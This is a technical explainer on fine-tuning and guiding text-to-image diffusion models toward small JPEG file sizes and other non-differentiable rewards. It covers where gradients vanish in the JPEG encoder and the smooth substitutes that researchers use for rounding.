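# Optimising generative models for JPEG file size and other non-differentiable objectives

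## The problem of training an image generator to make small files

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, and the resulting base model makes pictures that resemble the collection. Users often want something more specific, such as pictures that people find attractive, that show exactly what the prompt describes, or that take up little disk space. Researchers have used small file size as a standard test since 2023. Any image library can measure the size of a JPEG file exactly, but the measurement has no gradient, an indication of which small changes to the picture would make the file smaller, and neural networks learn almost entirely from gradients.

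### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models have become a dominant way of generating images, as Passaro, Lee and colleagues note in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026). During training, a program adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to real images, and a diffusion model's network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, a procedure called the sampler starts with an array of pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of it and repeats. Each round is called a denoising step. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues used 50 steps per image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model from 2022.

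In symbols, the sampler starts from $x_T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and draws each slightly cleaner version from

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $t$ counts down to zero. The network supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$. The spread $\sigma_t$ follows a fixed schedule. The finished image is $x_0$. (In Stable Diffusion the steps operate on a compressed representation of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the last one into pixels.)

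The network takes the prompt as an input at every step. Text-to-image systems commonly run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

Some samplers add random noise at each step, while others draw noise only at the start. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers both by writing the whole procedure as one function, $x_0 = M_\theta(z)$, where $z$ contains every random number the sampler draws. For a given prompt and weights, $z$ determines the image $x_0$.

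The same notation covers newer designs. A flow-matching network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image, and the sampler follows it in steps. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* that sampling usually takes tens to hundreds of network evaluations per image, and they study generators that need only one. These one-step generators are also functions from noise to image.

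### The reward and the gradient it lacks

A reward is a number that an objective assigns to a finished image, with higher numbers for better images. It can come from a network trained to predict human ratings, from a vision-language model that compares the image with the prompt, or, as with file size, from a few lines of ordinary code. Black's (2023) blog post on the work with Stable Diffusion, *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, defines the file-size reward as the negative of the image's size in kilobytes when saved as a JPEG, so shrinking a file from 60 kB to 40 kB raises the reward from −60 to −40.

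The constants differ from paper to paper. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) uses JPEG quality 95 and divides the size by 10,000. *ReDiF* (2025) also uses quality 95 but divides by 100 kB. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only after conversion, and not at all if the resolution or quality setting differs, because the objectives are then different.

To optimise a generator for a reward is to change something about how it generates, so that the average reward rises:

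$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,z}\big[\, r(M_\theta(z), c)\,\big].$$

The average runs over prompts and over random draws of noise. If everything in this expression were smooth, the method would be the standard one of deep learning: compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, take a small step uphill, repeat. The chain rule splits that gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0), \qquad x_0 = M_\theta(z).$$

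The factor $\nabla_{x_0} r$ describes how the reward changes with the image. For a 512 × 512 colour image, it is a list of 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value. Each number describes how the reward changes when that value increases slightly. The factor $\partial x_0 / \partial \theta$ describes how the image changes with the weights. The same rule applies to improving a single image by adjusting its noise, with $z$ in place of $\theta$.

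The derivative of the image is normally available, because the sampler is a long chain of differentiable network evaluations. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) computed it through all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They saved memory by storing only the input to each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, and by training a small set of added weights instead of the full network. This worked, but the gradients tended to explode as they passed through more steps, and the results were better when the computation covered only the last few steps, or even just the last one. According to *ImageReFL* (2025), most later implementations also leave out part of the chain because the full computation needs so much time and memory.

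For file size, the problem is entirely in $\nabla_{x_0} r$. A JPEG encoder rounds its numbers and then counts whole bits, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the size unchanged. *ReDiF* describes the reward as "piecewise constant in its input and its gradient is zero wherever it exists". Multiplying the derivative of the image by this zero gradient leaves the generator nothing to learn from. Tang and colleagues identify the same problem and use JPEG size as one of their examples. File size is therefore a black-box reward. An optimiser can evaluate it on any image but gets back only one number, whereas a differentiable reward would supply a gradient of hundreds of thousands of numbers.

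Training can be much faster when the reward has a gradient, which helps explain why people go to some trouble to recover one. Clark and colleagues used a reward that does have a gradient, the score of a network that rates how attractive a picture is. They report that their gradient method maximised this score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues, which used only the scores. That comparison dates from 2023 and does not show how large the difference would be for file size. The gap has probably narrowed too, because Passaro and colleagues cite speed-ups of up to about 50 times among methods that need no reward gradient.

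### Why researchers chose file size

File size is an attractive training objective because it makes a clean experiment. Retraining an image generator is not necessary to get smaller files, since lowering the JPEG encoder's quality setting shrinks them instantly.

Black and colleagues wanted an objective that prompting could not achieve. A text-to-image model learns what words mean from the captions on its training images, and people rarely mention file size in a caption. The model therefore has no way to connect a phrase such as "a 30 kB picture of a dog" with anything visible, and neither better prompts nor more training on captioned data helps. File size is also trivial to compute and needs no human judges. The researchers fixed the resolution at 512 × 512 so that the reward depended only on how compressible the image was. Their prompts each named one of 398 animals. They also ran the task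 in reverse, rewarding large files.

Researchers still use the test, now with newer models. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) trains on both versions, mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, while *Steepest Guidance* applies the test to FLUX, a newer generator, as its example of a non-differentiable reward. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) states explicitly that file size stands in for scientific objectives, including docking scores in drug discovery, which estimate how well a molecule binds to a target, and simulations of fluid flow.

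JPEG file size is easier to evaluate than the objectives it stands in for. A docking simulation can be slow, and faster versions are less accurate, while a JPEG encoder is fast and always gives the same result for the same image. Counting reward queries, meaning evaluations of the reward on one generated image each, is therefore more informative than counting hours of computing. Black and colleagues plot their results this way, on the grounds that evaluating the reward becomes the bottleneck in many practical applications. A method that needs 50,000 queries is practical for JPEG size but may not be for a simulation that runs overnight.

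### What an optimiser can change

An optimiser can raise the reward by changing the model's weights, changing the starting noise, or choosing among finished samples.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through a further round of training that starts from the base model. This is done once for each reward. Afterwards the model generates images at its ordinary speed, and the learned behaviour may carry over to prompts that were not used in training.

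Optimising the noise leaves the model unchanged. For each picture, the optimiser searches for a $z$ that the network turns into a high-reward image. The user can change the reward at any time, but has to wait for a new search whenever they generate a picture. Figures from Black and colleagues in 2023 give some idea of the difference, although they are for a related technique that steers the denoising steps towards a better aesthetic score. That technique took almost 2 minutes per image, compared with 4 seconds for a fine-tuned model on the same type of graphics processor.

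An even simpler method is to generate $N$ images, save them all as JPEGs and keep the smallest. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this method, known as best-of-$N$, the simplest approach, but warn that it can be very inefficient when the reward is hard to optimise. It can only return an image that the base model happened to generate. More elaborate versions choose among partly denoised images during generation.

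The list omits some methods, such as the null-text method, which adjusts the numerical code of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance and so alters neither the weights nor the noise. Like noise optimisation, it works on one image at a time, so it shares most of that approach's strengths and weaknesses.

### The price of leaving the base model

The average reward $J$ on its own is a poor description of what anyone wants. Its maximum is the smallest file that the format allows, for every prompt. Much of the field therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the base model:

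$$\max_p\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of images after optimisation and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution before it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $p$ concentrates on images that the base model seldom makes. A generator that produced only the 1% of the base model's images with the smallest files, in their original proportions, would have a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Uehara and colleagues call the two terms reward and naturalness.

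This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^\star(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\alpha},$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, substitute $p^\star$ into the objective, which then becomes $\alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^\star)$. Only the last part depends on $p$, and it is best when $p = p^\star$.

The solution keeps every image the base model could make and reweights its probability according to its reward. The constant $\alpha$ has the same units as the reward, here kilobytes, and an image that is smaller by $\alpha$ kilobytes gains a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in relative probability. A large $\alpha$ leaves the generator close to the base model, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the smallest files.

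Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a base model that receives the prompt "a dog" makes just three kinds of picture.

| Kind of picture | File size | Base model | α = 100 kB | α = 20 kB | α = 10 kB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a detailed garden | 100 kB | 90% | 85.2% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Dog on a plain background | 60 kB | 9% | 12.7% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Almost blank | 20 kB | 1% | 2.1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |
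| Average size | | 95.6 kB | 93.2 kB | 66.7 kB | 27.5 kB |

The user presumably wants the result in the middle row, but no value of $\alpha$ in the table reliably produces it. The penalty is large for the nearly blank picture because that picture is rare. The penalty does not measure whether the picture still shows a dog.

Papers use different notation for the constant, so they are easy to misread. Passaro and colleagues call it $\beta$, and Tang and colleagues call it $\lambda$. Hwang and colleagues also use $\beta$, but they multiply the reward by it, so a larger value lets the trained model differ more from the base model.

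The formula for $p^\star$ contains the reward but not its gradient, so the ideal distribution for file size is as well defined as the one for any smooth reward. The missing gradient only makes it harder to reach. One could sample from it by brute force, drawing pictures from the base model and keeping each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. In the invented example with $\alpha$ = 10 kB, that takes about 84 draws for every picture kept. For a real generator, with targets far below its usual file sizes, the number can become enormous.

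Practical methods only approximate this solution, and usually the penalty too. The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image is intractable to compute, so fine-tuning methods typically penalise differences between the old and new networks along the denoising steps. Passaro and colleagues point out that this restrains the sampling process and controls the resulting images only indirectly. The objective Black and colleagues maximised in 2023 had no penalty.

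Researchers get around the missing gradient in three ways. They replace the JPEG encoder with a smooth approximation and differentiate that, fine-tune the model using only the rewards of images it has sampled, or leave the model unchanged and search for a good image at generation time. Any of these can lower the file size and still fail the user, because the easiest way to shrink a JPEG is to remove content from the picture. When Black continued training for long enough, the model eventually destroyed all meaningful content in its images.

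## Where the gradient disappears in JPEG and in other discrete metrics

A JPEG encoder turns an image into a file through a fixed sequence of steps. Most of them are weighted sums, which are differentiable, but the gradient disappears at the steps that produce whole numbers.

The table lists the steps in the order given in ITU's *CCITT Recommendation T.81* (1993), the international standard for JPEG. The first takes place before the encoder begins.

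| Step | What happens | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the pixels | Software rounds each colour value to a whole number from 0 to 255 | Zero almost everywhere |
| Colour conversion | Red, green and blue become one brightness channel and two colour channels | Constant |
| Chroma subsampling | Each 2×2 group of colour values becomes one average | Constant |
| DCT | Each 8×8 block becomes 64 frequency strengths | Constant |
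| Quantisation | The encoder divides each strength by a step size and rounds | Zero almost everywhere |
| Run-length and Huffman coding | Whole numbers become codes of different lengths | Undefined |
| Writing the file | The encoder fills up the last byte | Undefined |

### The steps before quantisation

A generator produces colour values with many decimal places, but ordinary JPEG compression starts from 8-bit pixels, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The reward code in verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.jpeg_compressibility*, part of an open-source training library, multiplies each value by 255, rounds it and clips it to this range. Values of 0.501 and 0.503 both become 128, so the derivative is zero before compression begins. This rounding is only a storage convention, though, and a JPEG encoder written for training can omit it.

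The encoder next converts red, green and blue into a brightness channel and two colour channels. The brightness of a pixel is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

so raising the green value by one always raises the brightness by 0.587. Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020), in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff*, go through the encoder step by step and note that this conversion is a matrix multiplication with well-defined derivatives.

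Most encoders then shrink the two colour channels, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour. In the version that Luo and colleagues implemented, each 2×2 group of colour values becomes its average, so the derivative of the average with respect to each of the four values is 1/4. This optional step, chroma subsampling, reduces the 786,432 numbers in a 512 × 512 image to 393,216.

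After subtracting 128 from every value, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block:

$$F_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{4}\, C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f_{xy} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}.$$

Here $f_{xy}$ is a value in the block, $C_0 = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and every other $C$ equals 1. The 64 resulting DCT coefficients each give the strength of one wave pattern in the block. The DC coefficient, $F_{00}$, is eight times the block's average value. The other 63, called AC coefficients, correspond to patterns ranging from slow shading across the block to a fine checkerboard.

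The transform loses nothing, because the 64 coefficients are enough to reconstruct the 64 values exactly. It is another weighted sum, so the derivative of a coefficient with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, which is always less than 1/4. Production encoders do some of this arithmetic in whole numbers to save time, which adds small rounding errors, but the transform itself doesn't require rounding.

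### Quantisation

JPEG discards most of its information when it quantises the coefficients. The image-processing laboratory notes of Purdue University write the step as

$$q_{uv} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{F_{uv}}{\gamma\, Q_{uv}}\right).$$

The table $Q$ holds a step size for each of the 64 patterns, and $\gamma$ sets the overall quality. A larger $\gamma$ makes the steps larger, the file smaller and the picture worse. The textbook chapter *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard* reprints the brightness table that most software starts from, which begins with 16, 11, 10, 16 and 24. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, whose loss people are less likely to notice.

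The fourth coefficient in the top row of a block has a step size of 16. A value of 37.4 divided by 16 gives 2.34, which rounds to 2. Raising the coefficient to 39.9 gives 2.49, which still rounds to 2, but 40.1 gives 2.51, which rounds to 3. The decoder multiplies the rounded number by 16, so the coefficient in the displayed image is 32 for the first two values and 48 for the third.

Every value between 24 and 40 produces the same 2, so the slope in that range is zero. At 40 the output jumps and has no slope at all. Theis, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders*, faced the same obstacle when they trained neural networks to compress images. They describe the derivative of rounding as zero everywhere except at the whole numbers, where it is undefined. (For rounding to the nearest whole number, the undefined points are actually halfway between, at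 1.5, 2.5 and so on.)

The flat stretches are fairly wide compared with changes in pixel brightness. Changing one pixel by one level out of 255 moves the coefficient in the example by at most 0.17. An optimiser would have to change one well-placed pixel by about 15 levels, or about 15 well-placed pixels by one level each, to move the coefficient from 37.4 past 40. Some of the 393,216 coefficients in an image will always be close to a jump, so a visible edit nearly always changes the file. But a derivative describes the effect of vanishingly small edits, which leave the file unchanged.

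Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MetaCloak-JPEG*. They wanted to alter photographs of faces slightly so that image generators could not learn a person's appearance from them, even after JPEG compression. The gradients they computed through a standard JPEG step at quality settings of 50, 75 and 90 were exactly zero for every pixel. Their study is a proof of concept with four images, and it concerns the decompressed picture, not the file size. But the encoder counts bits after the same rounding, so the file size has no gradient either.

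### Run-length and Huffman coding

After quantisation, a block usually contains a few non-zero numbers and many zeros. The encoder saves space by reading the AC coefficients in zigzag order, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and writing a code only for those that are not zero. For each of these, the standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) defines a two-part symbol that gives the number of zeros skipped since the previous non-zero coefficient and a size category for the new one. An end-of-block symbol replaces all the zeros after the last non-zero coefficient.

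The *TIFF 6.0 Specification* explains, for JPEG data in TIFF files, that the size category is the number of binary digits in the coefficient, ignoring its sign. The numbers 2 and 3 are 10 and 11 in binary, so both are in category 2. Category 3 runs from 4, which is 100 in binary, to 7. For each symbol, the encoder looks up a Huffman code, a string of bits that is shorter for more common symbols. It then appends the magnitude bits, which specify the exact number within the category.

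The table continues the example with the Huffman codes that the standard gives as typical for brightness, assuming no zeros come directly before the coefficient.

| Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Category | Huffman bits | Magnitude bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 2.34 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 39.9 | 2.49 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40.1 | 2.51 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 55.9 | 3.49 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
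| 56.1 | 3.51 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

When the coefficient passes 40, the decoded image changes, but the encoder only replaces the magnitude bits 10 with 11, so the coefficient still takes four bits, as it does everywhere from 24 to 56. At 56, the rounded value goes from 3 to 4, which requires another magnitude bit and, with this table, a Huffman code that is one bit longer.

The number of bits a coefficient takes also depends on its neighbours. With the same codes, the sequence 1, 1, 4 takes 12 bits, while 1, 0, 4 takes 13. Setting the middle coefficient to zero makes the file slightly larger because the code for "one zero, then a number in category 3" is 7 bits long, compared with 3 bits when there is no zero. In *Differentiable bit-rate estimation for neural-based video codec enhancement*, Said, Singh and Pourreza (2023) describe the same difficulty in video formats, where the encoder exploits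 relations between coefficients even more. They conclude that summing separate estimates for each coefficient cannot approximate the bit count well.

The encoder stores each DC coefficient as the difference from the one in the previous block of the same channel, so brightening one block changes the codes for both that block and the next. In a flat area the difference is zero, which takes only two bits to store with the typical brightness codes.

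These rules explain why some images produce larger files than others. Fine texture fills a block with non-zero coefficients and moves the end-of-block symbol further back, while a smooth surface lets the encoder stop almost immediately. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files instead of small ones, the generator produced high-frequency noise and sharp edges.

Rounding and counting bits block gradients in different ways. Rounding is defined for any real number, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. The bit count has no slope at all, because a Huffman table covers only whole numbers. It lists the number of bits for 3 and for 4, but not for 3.1. Theis and colleagues therefore treat rounding and the bit count as two separate obstacles. A method that handles only the rounding, such as the straight-through estimator, can pass gradients through a compressed picture but still needs a rate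 proxy to obtain a gradient for its file size.

### Whole bytes and the smallest possible file

The encoder joins all the codes into one string of bits and pads the last byte. It inserts a zero byte after any byte with the value 255 in the coded data, because that value normally introduces a control marker. Changing a coefficient from 2 to 3 can therefore occasionally make the file a byte longer or shorter, even though the number of code bits is the same. A header with the quantisation and Huffman tables adds a few hundred bytes.

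The same rules set a lower limit on the size. A uniformly grey image of 512 × 512 pixels, saved with chroma subsampling and the typical Huffman codes, consists of 1,024 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, each with four brightness blocks and two colour blocks. An empty brightness block takes 6 bits and an empty colour block takes 4, so each square takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes. That makes 4,096 bytes, or about 4.7 kB with a typical header. With these settings, no image can get a file-size reward much above −4.7 when the unit is kilobytes.

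JPEG file size is a step function of the pixel values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Ordinary JPEG software also blocks the gradient, because the deep-learning framework PyTorch can only compute gradients for operations it has recorded, and it does not record what happens inside a separate JPEG program. For example, the PyTorch library TorchJPEG has a function that compresses an image in memory and returns the length of the result, and this output is documented as not differentiable. Rewriting the encoder in PyTorch would solve this problem, but PyTorch would then return the correct derivative of the rounding, which is zero.

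### Why ReLU is not a problem

A network can be trained even if some of its functions are not differentiable at every point. Many neural networks use ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, but networks with millions of ReLUs still train well. In the rare case that an input is exactly zero, the software uses one of the two slopes.

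ReLU works because its derivative is informative everywhere else. If an input is 3, the slope of 1 correctly predicts that raising the input a little will raise the output by the same amount. Adding up the slopes over a range gives the total change in the function:

$$\int_{-5}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}'(x)\,dx = 5 = \mathrm{ReLU}(5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-5).$$

For rounding, this calculation fails:

$$\int_{0}^{10} \mathrm{round}'(x)\,dx = 0, \qquad \mathrm{round}(10) - \mathrm{round}(0) = 10.$$

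A staircase function changes only at its jumps, where it has no derivative, and its derivative is zero everywhere else. A gradient-based optimiser stops when the gradient is zero, which normally means that it has reached a peak or a valley, but on a staircase it stops wherever it starts. A ReLU can fail in the same way if its inputs are negative for every training example, because its slope is then always zero and the weights feeding into it stop learning.

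The staircase still has an overall trend, which larger changes reveal. Raising the example coefficient from 20 to 60 increases the number of bits needed to encode it from 3 to 6, an average of 0.075 bits per unit. An optimiser could measure such trends by changing one colour value at a time and saving the image again, but a 512 × 512 image would need 786,432 reward queries for each gradient estimate. Averaging over random samples from the generator also smooths out the steps, which is why fine-tuning with sampled rewards can work.

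JPEG researchers have faced this problem for decades. Luo and colleagues review attempts since the early 1990s to find better quantisation tables. The attempts to reduce file size for a given picture quality used derivative-free methods, such as simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms, because the complete encoder was too complex to differentiate.

### How papers define the file-size reward

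The file-size reward depends on the encoder, the resolution, the quality setting and the unit. The table shows how the reward is defined in the original work, in two papers that state their quality setting, and in one piece of software.

| Definition | Quality setting | Unit | Reward for a file of 60,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Not stated in the paper | kB, according to Black's blog post | −60 |
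| verl-omni | 95 | 1,000 bytes | −60 |
| *Steepest Guidance* | 95 | 10,000 bytes | −6 |
| *ReDiF* | 95 | 100 kB | −0.6 |

The code in verl-omni is adapted from a PyTorch program that Black published. It is only weak evidence that the original experiments also used quality 95, because those ran on different software.

The reward's unit also affects settings that multiply or divide the reward. A KL penalty with $\alpha$ = 20 kB corresponds to $\alpha$ = 2 when the unit is 10,000 bytes, and to 0.2 when it is 100 kB. Copying the number without the unit would make the penalty ten or a hundred times too strong or too weak. *Steepest Guidance* multiplies the reward by a strength setting and tunes that setting separately for each model and reward. Black and colleagues rescaled the rewards for each prompt to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which cancels the unit.

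File sizes measured at one quality setting cannot be converted to another, because changing the setting can reverse which of two images is smaller. In the most common encoder software, quality 50 uses the standard table unchanged, while quality 95 makes the steps about ten times smaller, so a step of 16 becomes 2 after rounding. Suppose one block contains faint grain, with its first 20 AC coefficients all equal to 4, and another contains a strong edge, with its first 5 equal to 100. For simplicity, assume every coefficient in a block has the same step size.

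| Block | Bits with step size 2 | Bits with step size 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Faint grain | 84 | 4 |
| Strong edge | 69 | 34 |

With the small steps, the grainy block is the larger of the two. With the large steps, every grain coefficient rounds to zero, leaving only the end-of-block symbol. A generator trained at quality 95 can therefore gain a lot by removing faint grain, while one trained at quality 50 gains almost nothing.

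Resolution also affects file size. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has four times as many blocks as one of 512 × 512, so even a blank one takes up about 17 kB. Dividing file size by the number of pixels makes images easier to compare, but an enlarged picture is smoother within each block and needs fewer bits per pixel. File size depends on the encoder too. Luo and colleagues note that the JPEG standard specifies how to decompress a file but leaves the encoder some freedom. Some encoders compute new Huffman codes for each image, which makes the file smaller without changing the picture.

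Finally, base models produce images of very different file sizes before optimisation. *Steepest Guidance* reports results for the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", with 32 images per model. Before optimisation, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged a score of −14.35 (143.5 kB), and images from FLUX averaged −8.26 (82.6 kB). A final score of −8 would therefore be a large improvement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but hardly any for FLUX. The reduction from the same base model under the same settings is a much better measure of an optimisation method than the final score.

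### Other metrics without a gradient

A reward computed with ordinary code can still have a gradient. *Steepest Guidance* also uses a reward called blueness, the average over all pixels of the blue value minus the red and green values. It takes one line of code to compute, and for a 512 × 512 image, raising any blue value by one raises the reward by 1/262,144. The gradient disappears when the calculation includes a yes-or-no decision, a choice from a list, or a step outside the software that tracks derivatives.

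| Metric | How it works | Why it has no useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | A detection network finds objects, and a program counts those above a confidence threshold | The count changes only when a confidence crosses the threshold |
| Text-recognition accuracy | A program reads the text in the image and compares it with the intended text | The program chooses one character at a time, and each is either right or wrong |
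| BLEU and ROUGE | A program counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text | Words either match or do not |
| Docking score | A simulator searches for the best fit between a molecule and a target | The simulator usually returns a number without derivatives, and the best fit can switch suddenly |
| Human choice | A person looks at two images and picks one | There is no formula to differentiate |

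These cases differ in how easily one can recover a gradient. Suppose a detector finds three possible dogs with confidences of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.49, and counts those above 0.5, giving a count of two. Raising the last confidence to 0.51 increases the count to three, but raising it from 0.30 to 0.49 has no effect. The confidences come from a neural network and have gradients, so an optimiser can try to raise them directly instead of the count. The same is true of the probabilities that a text-recognition network assigns to each character.

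BLEU and ROUGE come from research on translation and summarisation. They can serve as rewards for images if a vision-language model first describes the image and a program compares the description with the prompt. BLEU is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big),$$

where $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the two texts. ROUGE, in its commonest form, measures the reverse, the share of the reference's sequences that the new text contains. If the reference is "a dog on a beach", then "a puppy on a beach" and "a tractor on a beach" both match four words out of five. The formula is smooth in $p_n$, but $p_n$ itself can only change when a whole word changes.

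Replacing the word matching with a smoother metric does not necessarily restore the gradient. Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image, then scored the description with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words using neural-network embeddings, so "puppy" counts as similar to "dog". But LLaVA still has to choose specific words, and a tiny change to the image normally leaves those words the same, so the gradient is lost before BERTScore is computed.

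The energy formula behind a docking score is often smooth, but the score is hard to differentiate because the software tries many positions for the molecule and reports the best one it finds, sometimes with a random element in the search. Human choices are even harder to optimise directly, since people also disagree with each other and with themselves. The usual substitute is a network that predicts their judgements, such as the one behind the aesthetic reward of Black and colleagues, which learned from 176,000 human ratings. Following the network's gradient improves the predicted judgement, but doesn't always produce results that people like more.

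Metrics also differ in how many values they can take. JPEG file size can take tens of thousands, so two images from the same generator almost never score the same, and an optimiser that uses only rewards can almost always rank them. A count has just a few possible values, and a test of whether the image shows the right scene has only two. If every sample fails the test, the rewards are identical and can't be used to rank the samples. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the base model never succeeded with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". They expected that training on this prompt alone would probably never have improved the results, and credit the improvement to training on other prompts at the same time. Success with file size is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle such sparse rewards.

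### When the generator's output is discrete

With a diffusion model, only the reward blocks the gradient. With a language model, generating the text blocks it too, because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list.

Suppose the model gives the word "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "dog" if it is below 0.6. If the number is 0.55 and a small change to the weights lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.59, the program still chooses "dog". The probabilities change smoothly as the weights change, but for a given random number the text stays the same and then jumps, like a rounded DCT coefficient. No gradient can pass back through that choice, even from a differentiable reward such as the score of a network that rates the text.

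| | Differentiable reward | Black-box reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Score from a network that rates images: the gradient reaches the weights | JPEG size: the gradient stops at the reward |
| Language model | Score from a network that rates text: the gradient stops at the choice of words | BLEU: the gradient stops at both |

Fine-tuning with sampled rewards was common for language models before researchers applied it to diffusion models, because a language model needs a way around the non-differentiable choice of tokens whatever its reward. With a diffusion model, researchers can also replace only the reward with a smooth approximation. Some image generators also work with tokens, choosing patches of an image from a fixed list as a language model chooses words. For those, a differentiable version of JPEG would still leave the choice of tokens non-differentiable.

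## Replacing the codec with a differentiable approximation

JPEG is a published algorithm, so anyone can rewrite it in a deep-learning framework and change the two operations that block the gradient. A smoother function replaces rounding, and a rate proxy replaces Huffman coding. The rate proxy is a smooth formula or model that estimates how many bits the codec would use. The colour conversion and the DCT stay as they are. The optimiser then lowers the estimated file size by gradient descent, and the real file should shrink with it if the estimate is good enough.

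### Substitutes for rounding

The simplest substitute for rounding is the straight-through estimator. The program rounds as usual in the forward pass, when it computes the image and its reward. In the backward pass, when it computes gradients, it treats the rounded value as equal to the input, so the slope is 1. This takes one line of code, which adds round(x) − x to x and marks the added part as a constant.

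In the example above, dividing the coefficient of 37.4 by the step size of 16 gives x = 2.34. The straight-through estimator rounds this to 2, as JPEG does, but uses a slope of 1 when computing gradients.

Shin and Song proposed a different function in 2017:

$$\tilde r(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3.$$

The rounding error is never more than 0.5, so cubing it makes it much smaller. At x = 2.34 the result is 2 + 0.34³ = 2.039, and the slope is 3 × 0.34² = 0.347. The slope is zero at every whole number and rises to 0.75 just before the halfway point.

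Another option uses the fact that x − round(x) is a sawtooth wave, which a sum of sine waves can approximate. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) builds its JPEG simulator on such a Fourier series, which has ten terms in the form that Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, gives:

$$\tilde r(x) = x - \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{(-1)^{k+1}}{k\pi} \sin(2\pi k x).$$

A gentler version subtracts only sin(2πx)/2π. It is a poorer imitation of a staircase, but it never slopes downwards.

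Finally, instead of rounding x, a program can add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to it. This produces errors of about the same size as rounding, and the slope is 1. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) traces this idea to work by Ballé and colleagues in 2016.

The table compares the methods at x = 2.34. The last column repeats the test used above for ReLU by adding up each method's slopes from x = 0 to x = 10. Real rounding rises by 10 over that range.

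| Method | Value at 2.34 | Slope at 2.34 | Sum of slopes from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-through estimator | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Cubic | 2.039 | 0.347 | 2.5 |
| Fourier series, ten terms | 1.984 | −1.88 | 10 |
| Single sine | 2.206 | 1.54 | 10 |
| Uniform noise | Between 1.84 and 2.84 | 1 | 10 |

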